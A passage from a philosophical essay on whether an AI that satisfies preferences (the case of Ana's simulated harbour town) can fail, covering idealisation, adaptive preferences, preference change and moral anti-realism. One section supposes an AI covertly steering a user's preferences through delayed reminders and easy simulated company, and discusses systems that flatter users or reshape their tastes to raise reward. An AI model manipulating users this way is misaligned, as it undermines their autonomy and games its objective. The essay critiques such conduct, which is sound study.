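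This objection applies closely to Ana. She must be able to live happily without anyone loving her to appreciate the harbour town from the inside, but she may have to need Marek's love to appreciate the marriage. An adviser who could switch between these attitudes would understand each life perfectly while she was living it. But when the AI asked her to choose between them, she would first have to settle on one attitude, which would largely determine her choice.

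Norlin replies that Rosati shows the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the objections affect only theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Ana's adviser would then be a recognisable human being, but she would be unsure about lives she couldn't imagine. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If Ana already wishes she were more sympathetic, the advice of a more sympathetic Ana has some connection with what she cares about. This reply doesn't help if she has no such wish.

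crazy88 and the co-author reply that an AI doesn't need a perfect definition of Ana's good. A philosopher who defines the good as what an idealised person would want must get every case right, but an AI that uses idealised preferences as evidence only has to be accurate enough to produce a decent outcome. The AI could model many Anas who had developed in different ways and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, instead of sending one Ana through every life. Nobody would need amnesia, and the AI could combine the Anas' conflicting advice.

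The outcome then depends on the voting rule. Suppose 60 of 100 Anas prefer the harbour town with a strength of 1 each, and 40 prefer the marriage with a strength of 3 each. A simple majority chooses the town by 60 to 40. If the AI adds up the strengths, the marriage wins by 120 to 60. To add them up, the AI needs a common scale for the preferences of Anas who have become very different people, and it isn't clear where it would get one.

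The parliament has other weaknesses, some of which crazy88 and the co-author admit. No member has lived every life, so each may misjudge the others' lives. If most possible lives would drive Ana mad, most of a random selection of Anas could be mad when they vote. And if the models are detailed enough to be conscious, the AI would be creating a hundred people to advise one. Still, the objections to a single all-knowing adviser are no reason to ignore better-informed advice altogether. If ninety-five of the hundred Anas strongly regretted moving to the town, the real Ana would presumably want to know.

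### Which idealised Ana?

Even if an AI could model any version of Ana, it would have to decide which versions count. The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory that makes a person's good depend on her desires should idealise those desires at all. Sobel explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, a weak battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, if Ana's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see what could be wrong with the ones she has. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise desires to get answers they already believe on other grounds.

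Sobel had argued that full-information accounts were unworkable, but he defends idealisation against this charge. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, you might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. You could do this without knowing or caring which flavour she will prefer. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, so the desire she forms is for the ice cream as it really is. Someone who wants a thing only because she has the wrong idea of it doesn't, in a sense, want *that thing*. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

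Sobel's defence covers some of the tests on Ana better than others. Giving her facts about the harbour town, or experience of it, helps her see what she is choosing. But making her more generous changes the person choosing, and doesn't obviously give her a more accurate idea of the town. Fred's case shows why one might still want that kind of change, since he could know everything about Steve and still want to kill him. The justification then has to be that Fred himself wishes to be free of hatred, and it works only for people who have such a wish.

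In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that none is privileged. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. He can't explain why, but says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. Galaxy Joe says that choosing a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he can't tell whether his agreement would reflect wisdom or just a very large change in him.

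His smaller examples are harder to dismiss. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. If you are an altruist, you have to decide whether your idealised self has read it. Or suppose that people who visit a blissful experience machine come to regard it as the best thing in life, because their brains get such a strong reward from it. You might call this an addiction before your own visit, but afterwards you would call it a discovery. Ana's ten years in the harbour town raise the same doubt, because they may have taught her how good the life is or made her into someone who thinks so.

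Carlsmith looks for a way to choose the right idealisation and finds problems with each candidate. An AI could use a standard that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, such as full information. That would correct Fred's mistake, but it wouldn't settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. Adding vivid imagination, empathy or calm would help, but somebody would have to decide that Ana's calm judgement counts for more than her passionate one.

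The AI could instead ask Ana how she would like to be idealised, but she may not know, or her answer may change within a day. Some people would choose a method that kept them ignorant for ever. The AI could avoid that by asking how an idealised Ana would like to be idealised, but then it needs to know which idealised Ana to ask. Her approval of the process that made her is not enough to justify it. If an AI brainwashed someone into wanting only to make paperclips, that person would probably approve of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips.

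Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, acknowledges that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. For this and other reasons, it recommends against giving the first advanced AI such a target. But it maintains that there can still be a reasonable idea of what helps someone whose preferences are somewhat inconsistent. For example, someone might prefer onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No topping is best for this person, but you could offer all three at once and see which one they take, and you could certainly avoid poisoning them.

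Carlsmith accepts that different methods of idealising a person might converge on the same answer. Even if they don't, hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. A commenter on his essay suggests proceeding in small steps, where each slightly improved self approves the next. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable, and it is more cautious than consulting a vastly enhanced self directly. Each step still requires a judgement about what counts as an improvement.

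These replies work best where nearly everyone agrees. If all the methods told Ana to stay out of the harbour town, her critic would have a strong case without knowing which method was right. But the methods are likely to disagree about Ana, because she has made no obvious mistake and both lives have merits. Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisers whom we can follow or ignore. An AI could follow him by telling Ana what several of them would say and letting her decide. It would then be satisfying her actual preference after giving her unusually good advice.

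### The dilemma for the critic

Suppose the makers choose an idealisation, the AI runs it, and the idealised Ana still wants the harbour town. Her critic can accept the result and withdraw the complaint, or hold that a life without mutual love is a poor one even if the person living it would prefer it under ideal conditions. The second view is respectable, but it appeals to something beyond preference, and the critic could have held it without running the test.

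The makers could instead adjust the idealisation until Ana rejects the town. Most crudely, they could stipulate that no fully rational person would settle for a simulated lover. They could also give her ten years with Marek and only a weekend in the town, or always put the marriage last so that she remembers it best. In each case the makers would be building their own view of love into the design, and the AI would attribute that view to Ana.

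Yudkowsky recognised this danger in his own proposal. If programmers tamper with the process to make sure it comes out right, he writes, they "may as well abandon that solution entirely". He would not even write inalienable rights into the starting design, because he expects that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. But he also says he would decline to help people get certain things even if their idealised wishes agreed on them. He allows himself to refuse an outcome on ethical grounds, as long as he doesn't rewrite it and present the result as what people really want.

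If Carlsmith is right, makers can't keep their values out entirely, because every idealisation involves some. But they can avoid choosing an idealisation because of the answer it gives. In an ice-cream test, the designer doesn't need to know which flavour will win. Ana's AI could likewise give her equal time in both lives, try both orders, and accept whatever she says. The makers would still have decided to give each life equal time, but before they knew which life this favoured.

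The idealised Anas might also split evenly between staying and leaving. Yudkowsky advises that when an AI can't predict what humanity would choose, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. The harbour town keeps Ana's options fairly open, since she has kept her flat and can go home. CelestAI's pony world does this badly, because uploading destroys the body.

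## What if the AI helped to produce the preference?

Ana asked for the harbour town without prompting from her AI. In a different history, she starts out preferring human company, and the AI spends a year changing that. It reminds her of her cousin's birthday party a day late. It offers her simulated conversations in the evenings, when she is tired and they seem easier than phoning a friend. It never lies to her. By the end of the year she asks for the town in the same words, and she is just as happy there.

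A request that the AI brought about is much weaker evidence of what would suit her than an unprompted one, because it mostly shows how persuasive the AI is. An onlooker who saw only her life in the town could not tell which kind of request had led to it. If she finds out that the AI influenced her, she may also feel that somebody else has chosen her life.

Not every theory of welfare gives weight to that feeling. For a hedonist, how Ana came to want the town matters only if it affects how happy she is. A simple desire theorist could even say that the AI benefited her, much as Heathwood accepts that the billionaire's drug would make your life better.

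### Sour grapes

In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter that first appeared in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable to ask why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor reason for withholding them. Elster calls wants that form this way adaptive preferences.

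People can have adaptive preferences long before they use an AI. Someone who has eaten alone for ten years may decide that dinner parties are tedious, and an AI that learns from her behaviour will infer that she has no interest in company. Gabriel gives adaptive preferences as one reason not to align AI with revealed preferences, because the AI could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

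Elster doesn't object to "character planning", in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit their options. It is hard to say how this differs from what the fox did. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, rejects several answers. The difference can't be that the fox's change had a cause, because planning has causes too. It also can't be that the fox changed unconsciously, because people get hungry without planning to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

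Colburn's own answer is that the fox was under covert influence, meaning an influence that could explain his preference only if he was unaware of it. Colburn borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience start to want ice cream and think this is because it is delicious. If they learn about the adverts, they will either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the adverts no longer explain a sincere preference.

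Ana's AI could therefore show her the late reminder and explain why it was late. If she still wants the town, for reasons she can defend, the preference is her own in a way it wasn't before. But Colburn says only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for a preference to be independent, not that it is sufficient. An AI could tell Ana that it was going to make her fond of the town, then do so through a year of charming conversation, without any covert influence.

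Other philosophers pay more attention to what people end up wanting. Serene Khader, who writes mainly about women living in poverty and oppression, defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and that we don't think she would have formed in good ones (quoted by Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, similarly holds that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are bad bases for social policy. But Nussbaum wants policy to make people able to do certain things without forcing them to. An AI that followed her approach would make sure that Ana really could have human company, and Ana could ignore the offer.

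Khader's definition may not cover Ana, since a healthy woman with savings and a language to learn may well have *basic* flourishing. Khader also warns against seeing adaptive preferences where there are none. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes her example of a woman who risks catching HIV because she doesn't want to anger her husband. The woman accepts unprotected sex because she needs his income and wants to be physically safe, not because she prefers it. Similarly, a man who moves into a fantasy world because he can't afford the rent outside may not have come to like simulations. An AI that judged by his choice would improve the simulation instead of helping him get the flat he wants.

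Outsiders don't always regard such attitudes as defective. The survey study *Adaptive Preferences* asked laypeople about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted to it, but they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of her identity. Someone can accept all of that and still think her circumstances are terrible.

### Ordinary change

People's wants also change as they learn and grow older. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an AI that aims at informed preferences can cope with changes that come from learning. But Ana might also take up a new way of life and come to value it, or her tastes might drift. In these cases neither her old preference nor her new one is better informed, and the AI needs some other reason to favour one of them.

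*Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of psychology to support its claim that interaction with an AI always shapes what people want. People often value an option more after they have chosen it, especially if they had no strong preference before. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Even asking people what they want can change the answer. If an AI asks Ana whether she would rather see her cousin or talk to her partner tonight, it suggests that she can't do both.

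The paper also cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the mix of posts they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. The shift was an average across a large group, and it doesn't show that a feed can remake anyone's values. But the evidence as a whole makes it hard to believe that an AI could talk to someone every day for years without affecting her preferences. It could still influence her much less than the AI that held back the birthday reminder.

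### Two policies for Ana

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, an AI tries to maximise one fixed reward function, which scores the results of its actions. In theirs, the person has a state of mind, θ, that can change, and each state has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's actions affect both the world and θ, so the same action can get different scores depending on which state's reward function is used. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every state of mind the person could reach.

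Suppose Ana at first values human company at 6 and simulated company at 4. Policy A leaves these values unchanged and gives her human company. Policy B changes them to 3 and 9, respectively, and gives her simulated company.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Score by her original preferences | 6 | 4 |
| Score by her later preferences | 3 | 9 |

Policy A is better by Ana's original preferences, and Policy B is better by her later ones. Choosing Policy B because it has the highest score in the table assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If Policy B had only made Ana more emphatic about everything, her scores would have gone up without her being any better off.

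The woman with the later preferences will exist only if the AI carries out Policy B. Another reply is therefore that those preferences don't count, because under Policy A the 3 reflects the preferences of someone who never exists. But under Policy B she will exist, and it will be too late to dismiss her preferences as irrelevant.

We can't settle the matter from the numbers alone, because the same numbers fit very different stories. Suppose a man values drinking alone at 6 and sober evenings with friends at 4, and a treatment programme would change these values to 3 and 9. The table is the same, but nearly everyone would choose the treatment. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story, but not the mathematics, can make an objectionable influence look desirable.

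An AI that adds up Ana's satisfaction as she feels it each year has a strong incentive to choose Policy B. Policy A gives her 6 points a year, or 60 over ten years. Suppose changing her preferences takes a year, during which she has simulated company but still values it at only 4. Policy B then gives her 4 points in the first year and 9 in each of the next nine, for a total of 85. Policy B is behind 4 to 6 after one year but ahead 13 to 12 after two.

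In this example, an AI that planned only one year ahead would leave Ana's preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting with two states of mind and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could be before, an AI that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change. Planning only a short way ahead has its own dangers. For example, an AI that does so may recommend clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but later causes users to stop trusting its recommendations.

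### Whose preferences should count?

The makers of Ana's AI could adopt any of several rules.

| Rule | Result for Ana | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her original preferences | Policy A | The AI may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Follow her later preferences | Policy B | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Act only where both sets agree | Depends on how she would live without the AI | The AI may have to do nothing, or have no way to choose |
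| Have no influence on her preferences | Policy A | It rules out teaching and therapy, and may be impossible |
| Influence her only in ways she would endorse | Depends on when she is asked | The AI may also produce the endorsement |

The rule of following a person's original preferences works well for Ana, but it would serve other people badly. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those wishes, it will encourage the patterns even when he would otherwise have begun to question them. The rule also doesn't always prevent the AI from changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

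Following later preferences has the opposite fault. Alice asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If the AI's aim is her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly content with fast food, though she would have been horrified by this when she made the request. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, because people judge each answer after reading it, so an answer can influence their judgement by flattering them.

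To make both sets of preferences count, Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If several policies qualify, the AI must choose one that no other qualifying policy beats by one set of preferences while being at least as good by all the others.

If Ana would have human company anyway, doing nothing is equivalent to Policy A, and Policy B fails because it is 2 points worse by her original preferences. But suppose she would eat alone every night without the AI, a life worth 2 by her original preferences and 1 by her later ones. Both policies would then improve her life by both standards, and neither would be better than the other by both, so the rule would allow either. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Even when the rule allows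 more, as it does in this second case, it can leave the main question unanswered.

A rule against all influence requires her preferences to develop just as they would have without the AI. They could still develop badly, since she might have adapted to her loneliness as the fox adapted to his hunger. The rule would also prohibit much useful work, because people go to teachers and therapists partly to be changed.

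The last rule fits Ana's likely complaint best, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about being changed, because it scores the AI's actions and not the shift from one reward function to another. But a score can depend on the order of events. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) gives the example of a diner who is rewarded only if dessert follows the main course. A score for Ana might similarly depend on whether she came to like the town through open conversation or through late reminders.

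The makers would still have to decide when to ask for her endorsement. *Constructive Alignment* has the person judge by the preferences she has at the end, and at the end of Policy B Ana would happily endorse it. The paper therefore adds constraints. The AI should not worsen her factual errors, and when unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It also may not move her preferences more than a set distance from where they would otherwise have been. One simple measure adds the two changes in Ana's values, 3 and 5, to get a distance of 8, so a limit of 5 would block Policy B and a limit of 10 would allow it. The paper leaves the limit for others to set.

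The makers could ask Ana beforehand instead. That would stop the AI from manufacturing her consent after the fact, but people often refuse changes they would have been right to accept. A twelve-year-old boy, for example, might be appalled to hear that he will one day enjoy gardening.

Some more recent work focuses less on which preferences should count and more on the conditions in which people form them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) examines whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their goals. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that autonomy affects how people form their wants, so it is more than another thing they may want. If it were only another want, an AI could make up for its loss with enough pleasant company. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises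 the concern that people will lose the capacity to question and revise what they want.

By these tests, Ana's freedom to leave the town counts in the AI's favour, and the late reminder counts heavily against it. But an AI that left every option open and made one far more charming might do quite well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the AI to behave like a good assistant, who lets a person's values grow without manipulation and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard options is better. This depends on people's judgement of what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about relying on that judgement, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

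### Asking to be changed

Suppose that in her eleventh year Ana grows bored with the harbour town. She asks the AI to remove her boredom so she can keep enjoying the town, as Yudkowsky's friend planned to do for his million years. The AI didn't suggest this, and it explains exactly what the change would involve.

Ana's request has a lot in its favour. She knows what is changing her and why, so the influence isn't covert, and this looks like a clear case of character planning. People often do milder versions of this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention practising an art form to appreciate it better. Ana wants the change now and will presumably be glad of it once she no longer gets bored. A rule against all influence would still forbid it, which seems a strange way to protect her.

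But practice can fail, and someone who practises the piano for a year may learn from it that she doesn't like playing. Removing Ana's boredom would work just as well in a terrible town as in a good one, so her contentment afterwards would be very little evidence of what the town is like. The AI doesn't have to refuse for that reason. Painkillers work on a broken leg as well as on a bruise, and people are right to take them, but a doctor should still examine the leg.

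It also matters where Ana's request comes from. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Losing her reluctance would hardly make her more autonomous, since it may be the one part of her that her upbringing failed to change. Ana's boredom could be like that reluctance if the AI has spent ten years praising the town, just as CelestAI had arranged for Lars to ask for his own alteration. Her request deserves more trust if she wants to stay because she is halfway through a novel in the town's language.

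The AI could remove Ana's boredom for a month, let it return, and ask her again. She would then know what she was asking for, although a month can't show her what decades would be like. It matters that she answers while she can still be bored, because after a permanent change she might never again have a reason to reconsider.

### Execution failure or target failure?

A target of "satisfying Ana's preferences" doesn't specify which preferences the makers mean. If they mean the ones she started with, Policy B is an execution failure, because it gives her 4 when she could have had 6. If they mean her satisfaction at each moment, Policy B meets the target extremely well, and anyone who objects to the late reminder has to say the target was wrong. If they mean preferences she forms without hidden steering, Policy B is an execution failure even though Ana has no complaint.

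Makers may settle this question through their choice of training method, even if they never consider it. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time in effect targets the user's satisfaction at each moment, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. If such a system changes people's tastes to get more clicks, it has done what its training specified, so this is a target failure even if its makers call it a malfunction.

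Removing Ana's boredom is different because she asked for it. If the AI's target includes her wishes about her own mind, and the AI does exactly what she wanted, it has not failed in execution, so any failure must lie in the target.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes another danger, called preference laundering, in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want through long interaction. Suppose a company earns money for every month that someone spends in a harbour town, and its AI learns to make people want to stay. The company gets its revenue, but the residents' original preferences may have gone unmet. A survey would find the residents content and loyal, so to detect the failure, an investigator would need a record of what they wanted before they started using the AI.

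## Can an outcome be judged a failure if there are no moral facts?

Ana's cousin writes to the company that made Ana's AI. She says it was wrong to build the harbour town, because Ana now lives with nobody who loves her. She isn't complaining on her own behalf, since Ana still visits. An engineer named Viktor, who studied some philosophy at university, replies with an argument:

1. There are no moral facts.
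2. Therefore no outcome is objectively worse than any other.
3. Therefore an outcome that everyone affected prefers cannot be a failure.

"Objectively" here means independently of what anyone thinks or feels. If the argument is sound, neither the cousin nor anyone else has grounds to call a life bad when the person living it prefers it. But Viktor may be wrong about the first step, and even if he is right, it isn't obvious that the other two steps follow.

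### How likely is the first step?

Most philosophers would reject Viktor's claim. In the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 62% of 1,719 philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. PhilPeople also gives results for a more detailed question, on which 1,024 philosophers could choose more than one answer. 32% favoured naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27% favoured non-naturalism, on which they are something beyond it. Another 21% chose constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Constructivists believe that moral facts exist but depend on us. Only error theorists and perhaps expressivists, at most about 16% of the group, would accept Viktor's exact words.

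Neither a vote nor common sense can settle whether there are moral facts. Many philosophers assume that ordinary people are realists, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, it is doubtful that ordinary people have a firm opinion. Studies that seem to show a belief in objective morality may only show that people think the same rules apply to everybody. People are also reluctant to defer to experts on moral questions, which would be strange if they thought of moral facts as being like facts about chemistry. Even a strong intuition can be wrong. For example, many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but it goes straight. Realists also have to explain how a fact could place demands on us regardless of what we want.

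The philosopher Toby Ord thought that people who write about AI were far too confident about whether there are moral facts. In a 2010 comment under the forum post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, he observed that many of them combined anti-realism with the belief that human values are complex, meaning that they don't reduce to a few simple rules. He agreed that these views go well together, because if value depends on what humans are like, it can be as untidy as humans are, and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, is no objection. But he thought that realism and simple value also go well together, and that people on the forum gave that combination almost no chance. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 56% of philosophers sided with realism and 28% with anti-realism. Ord couldn't see how even a specialist's confidence in either view could fall outside 30% to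 70%.

His pairings matter for the harbour town because Yudkowsky's main objection to simulated partners was that they would make human life less complex. If value is simple, such as happiness alone, losing that complexity is harmless as long as people stay happy. If value is complex because humans are, the loss is bad by the standards of people who value complexity, but someone who doesn't value it has made no mistake. The objection therefore fits best with anti-realism, but under anti-realism the objection has little authority over anyone who disagrees. The pairings are only tendencies, though, and a realist can believe in a long list of separate goods.

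Complex values also don't guarantee a complex future, as the post argues. It imagines an alien who has every ordinary human value but wants much more strongly to fill the universe with "orgasmium". If he passed his values on to a superintelligent AI, it would follow those complicated values faithfully and produce a very simple universe.

One commenter who replied to Ord looked up the figures for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, and found realism only slightly ahead, by 42.5% to 38.2%. Ord said this changed little, because 95% confidence in anti-realism would still be far too high for a non-expert. The commenter also suspected that religion explained much of the support for realism, since 87% of philosophers of religion were realists and 55% of philosophers of biology were anti-realists. He offered to bet at three to one that anti-realists would be ahead among specialists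 who were also atheists. Joel Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 59% of atheist philosophers in the 2020 survey were realists. Religion is therefore a poor explanation of realism's lead in the profession as a whole, though this figure doesn't settle the bet, which was only about specialists.

A commenter called Roko asked what difference moral facts would make. He argued that an AI that only wants paperclips could agree that respect for human rights is a moral requirement and go on making paperclips. He was interested only in "strong" realism, the view that all or nearly all sufficiently intelligent and well-informed beings would agree on what to do with the universe. Ord replied that this turns a philosophical claim into a prediction about aliens. He thought the prediction was false, although he wouldn't be surprised by considerable agreement between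 very different beings. Roko is right that an AI won't act on moral facts just because they exist. But its makers still have to decide what it should act on, and if there are moral facts, they could get that decision wrong.

### What four anti-realists could say to Ana

If realism is false, what the cousin can still say depends on which alternative is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three: moral judgements aren't meant to state truths, they are meant to but never do, or some are true but only because of something about us. It treats relativism separately, because a relativist could believe that different castes have different duties as a matter of objective fact. Gilbert Harman's relativism is still anti-realist in the sense used here, because he based moral truth on agreements between people.

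J. L. Mackie, who defended error theory in a 1977 book, thought that people who make moral claims try to describe the world and fail. He saw no good reason to believe in facts that by themselves require everyone who knows them to act, which would be unlike anything else we know of. The usual conclusion, as PhilPapers summarises it, is that our moral judgements are typically false, and that we may be projecting our feelings onto the world when we make them. If so, the cousin's claim that it was wrong to build the town is untrue, and so is any claim by Viktor that the company had a moral duty to respect Ana's wishes. The cousin can still point out that nobody in the town loves Ana, or that Ana used to enjoy having people to supper. These ordinary facts may move her, but if they don't, the cousin has no moral fact to appeal to.

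Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes. In A. J. Ayer's early version, calling theft wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. This is difficult to reconcile with the way people talk, because someone who loves harbour towns can say, "If it was wrong to build one harbour town, it was wrong to build ten," without disapproving of anything.

Simon Blackburn tried to solve such problems with quasi-realism, which aims to show that expressivists are entitled to speak of moral truth. He argued that they can even call an act wrong whatever we feel about it. On his view, kicking a dog is wrong because of the dog's pain, not because we disapprove, and someone who says so is expressing an attitude towards kicking dogs. The cousin could therefore say that building the town was wrong, that Ana and Viktor are mistaken, and that it would have been wrong even if the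 cousin had liked the idea. A realist could say little more, but Ana can say the opposite just as legitimately, and nothing outside their attitudes makes either of them right.

Constructivists believe in moral facts that depend on us, as the price of a diamond depends on what people will pay. In Sharon Street's version, what someone has reason to do follows from what she already values, together with the ordinary facts. If Ana values being needed and hasn't noticed that nobody in the town needs her, the cousin can tell her that she is making a mistake by her own standards, and Ana can't easily dismiss that. But if her values are consistent and favour the town, she has no reason to leave. Street accepts the same kind of result even for an emperor whose perfectly consistent values favour torture. Constructivists who follow Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, hope to show that some values follow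 from being a rational agent at all. If they succeed, the cousin might have an argument that applies to Ana whatever she cares about, but the cousin would still have to show that those values rule out the harbour town.

Harman thought it makes sense to tell someone that she ought to do something only if she shares the understanding behind that judgment. He imagined a contented professional killer who grew up among criminals and cares nothing for outsiders. We can call the killer an enemy and try to stop him, but Harman thought it odd to say that he *ought* not to kill, because he has no reason to listen. Ana and her cousin grew up in the same family and may share the understanding that relatives look after each other. The cousin could then tell Ana that she ought to come home when somebody is ill. But if they don't share an understanding that a woman should look for a human partner, the cousin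 can call the town a bad thing but can't tell Ana that she ought to leave it.

Of the four, only Mackie would say the cousin's moral complaint must be untrue. The other three allow her to make it, but disagree about what she could say to someone unmoved by it.

### Failing by a stated standard

Suppose a town orders a bridge to carry forty-tonne lorries, and it collapses under a van. We can say the bridge has failed without a theory of morality. Even if the townspeople came to prefer the ruin to a working bridge, it would still have failed as a bridge. So the third step of Viktor's argument is wrong as it stands, because people can prefer something that falls short of a standard.

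Mackie himself made a similar point about sheepdog trials. If the rules are definite enough, how well a dog has done is a matter of fact, even if there are no objective values.

The cousin could therefore ask what the company set out to do. If its specification required residents to keep as many close friends as they would have had otherwise, she could count Ana's friends and perhaps show that the design had failed. If it required only that the AI give people what they ask for, the design passed, but she could still look for a broader purpose. If the founders wrote that they wanted to help people live well together, for example, she could argue that the specification served that purpose badly.

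Viktor and the cousin disagree about what the AI is for, whereas people rarely disagree about what a bridge is for. If the founders wanted only to give people what they ask for, the cousin can still judge the outcome by her own standard, and Ana's life may fall short of it. But Viktor can then ask why he should care about that standard.

### Worse for Ana

In his second step, Viktor extends his claim about morality to every kind of better and worse. But a late frost is bad for tomatoes whether or not there are moral facts, and "this life is bad for Ana" may be a similar kind of claim. It is about how her life goes for her, and doesn't by itself imply that anyone has done wrong.

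On some theories of welfare, claims about how well off someone is are matters of fact. If welfare is happiness, whether Ana would be better off elsewhere depends on her psychology. If welfare is getting what one wants, Tomas, who is deceived about his simulated wife, is badly off in at least that respect. An error theorist about morality can accept all of this.

Philosophers don't seem to take the same view of all kinds of value. In the 2020 survey, 62% favoured moral realism, but only 44% thought that aesthetic value was objective and 32% that the meaning of life was. So someone can be an anti-realist about one kind of value without being an anti-realist about the others.

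Someone could still extend Mackie's argument to welfare. If it is puzzling how a fact could require everyone to act, it is also puzzling how a fact could give Ana a reason to want something she doesn't care about. Hedonists and desire theorists can largely avoid this puzzle by saying that welfare just is pleasure or fulfilled desire. An objective list theorist who puts mutual love on the list has more difficulty avoiding it.

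The cousin's complaint relies on the theory that is hardest to defend without moral facts, while Ana seems to be doing well according to the theories that are easiest to defend without them. Separating welfare from morality defeats the second step as Viktor wrote it, but this helps Tomas more than it helps the cousin.

### Does it follow that the AI should defer?

Viktor might now stop trying to prove that the design succeeded and argue only that, since there are no moral facts, nobody has any business overruling what people want. In *Interlude*, a chapter from 1972, the philosopher Bernard Williams attacked a very similar argument, which he called vulgar relativism and thought "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". On this view, "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and what is right for a society is to be understood by its function there,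 such as helping to hold the society together. The conclusion is that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

Pomona College's *Williams on Relativism* (2019), a set of course notes, explains that Williams found the relativist argument against interfering with other societies inconsistent. It starts by denying that anything is right or wrong except for a particular society, and ends with a rule about interference that is supposed to apply to everyone. A relativist can consistently say that tolerance is right for *us*, but if another society's morality requires it to interfere, she can't add that doing so is wrong independently of any society's morality.

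Viktor's argument has the same gap. If no outcome is objectively worse than another, then frustrating everyone's preferences is not objectively worse than satisfying them. An AI that ignored Ana's request and filled her flat with gravel would be no more of an objective failure than one that built her a harbour. Anti-realism rules out the cousin's moral facts, but it also rules out any that might have supported deference.

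Viktor could answer that deference needs no justification because it just means leaving people alone. That may be fair when someone wants to sit undisturbed in her own kitchen. But the company designed a harbour, a language and a man for Ana, and it could have spent that effort on something else. Viktor may have good reasons for choosing to satisfy preferences. He may like people to have what they want, or hate bossiness, or think that a company that overrules its customers will soon lose them. But these reasons come from his own values and interests, not from the absence of moral facts.

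### Whose values are these?

Viktor replies that when the cousin picks a standard and judges Ana's life a failure for falling short of it, she is only stating her own values. Many people find this objection decisive.

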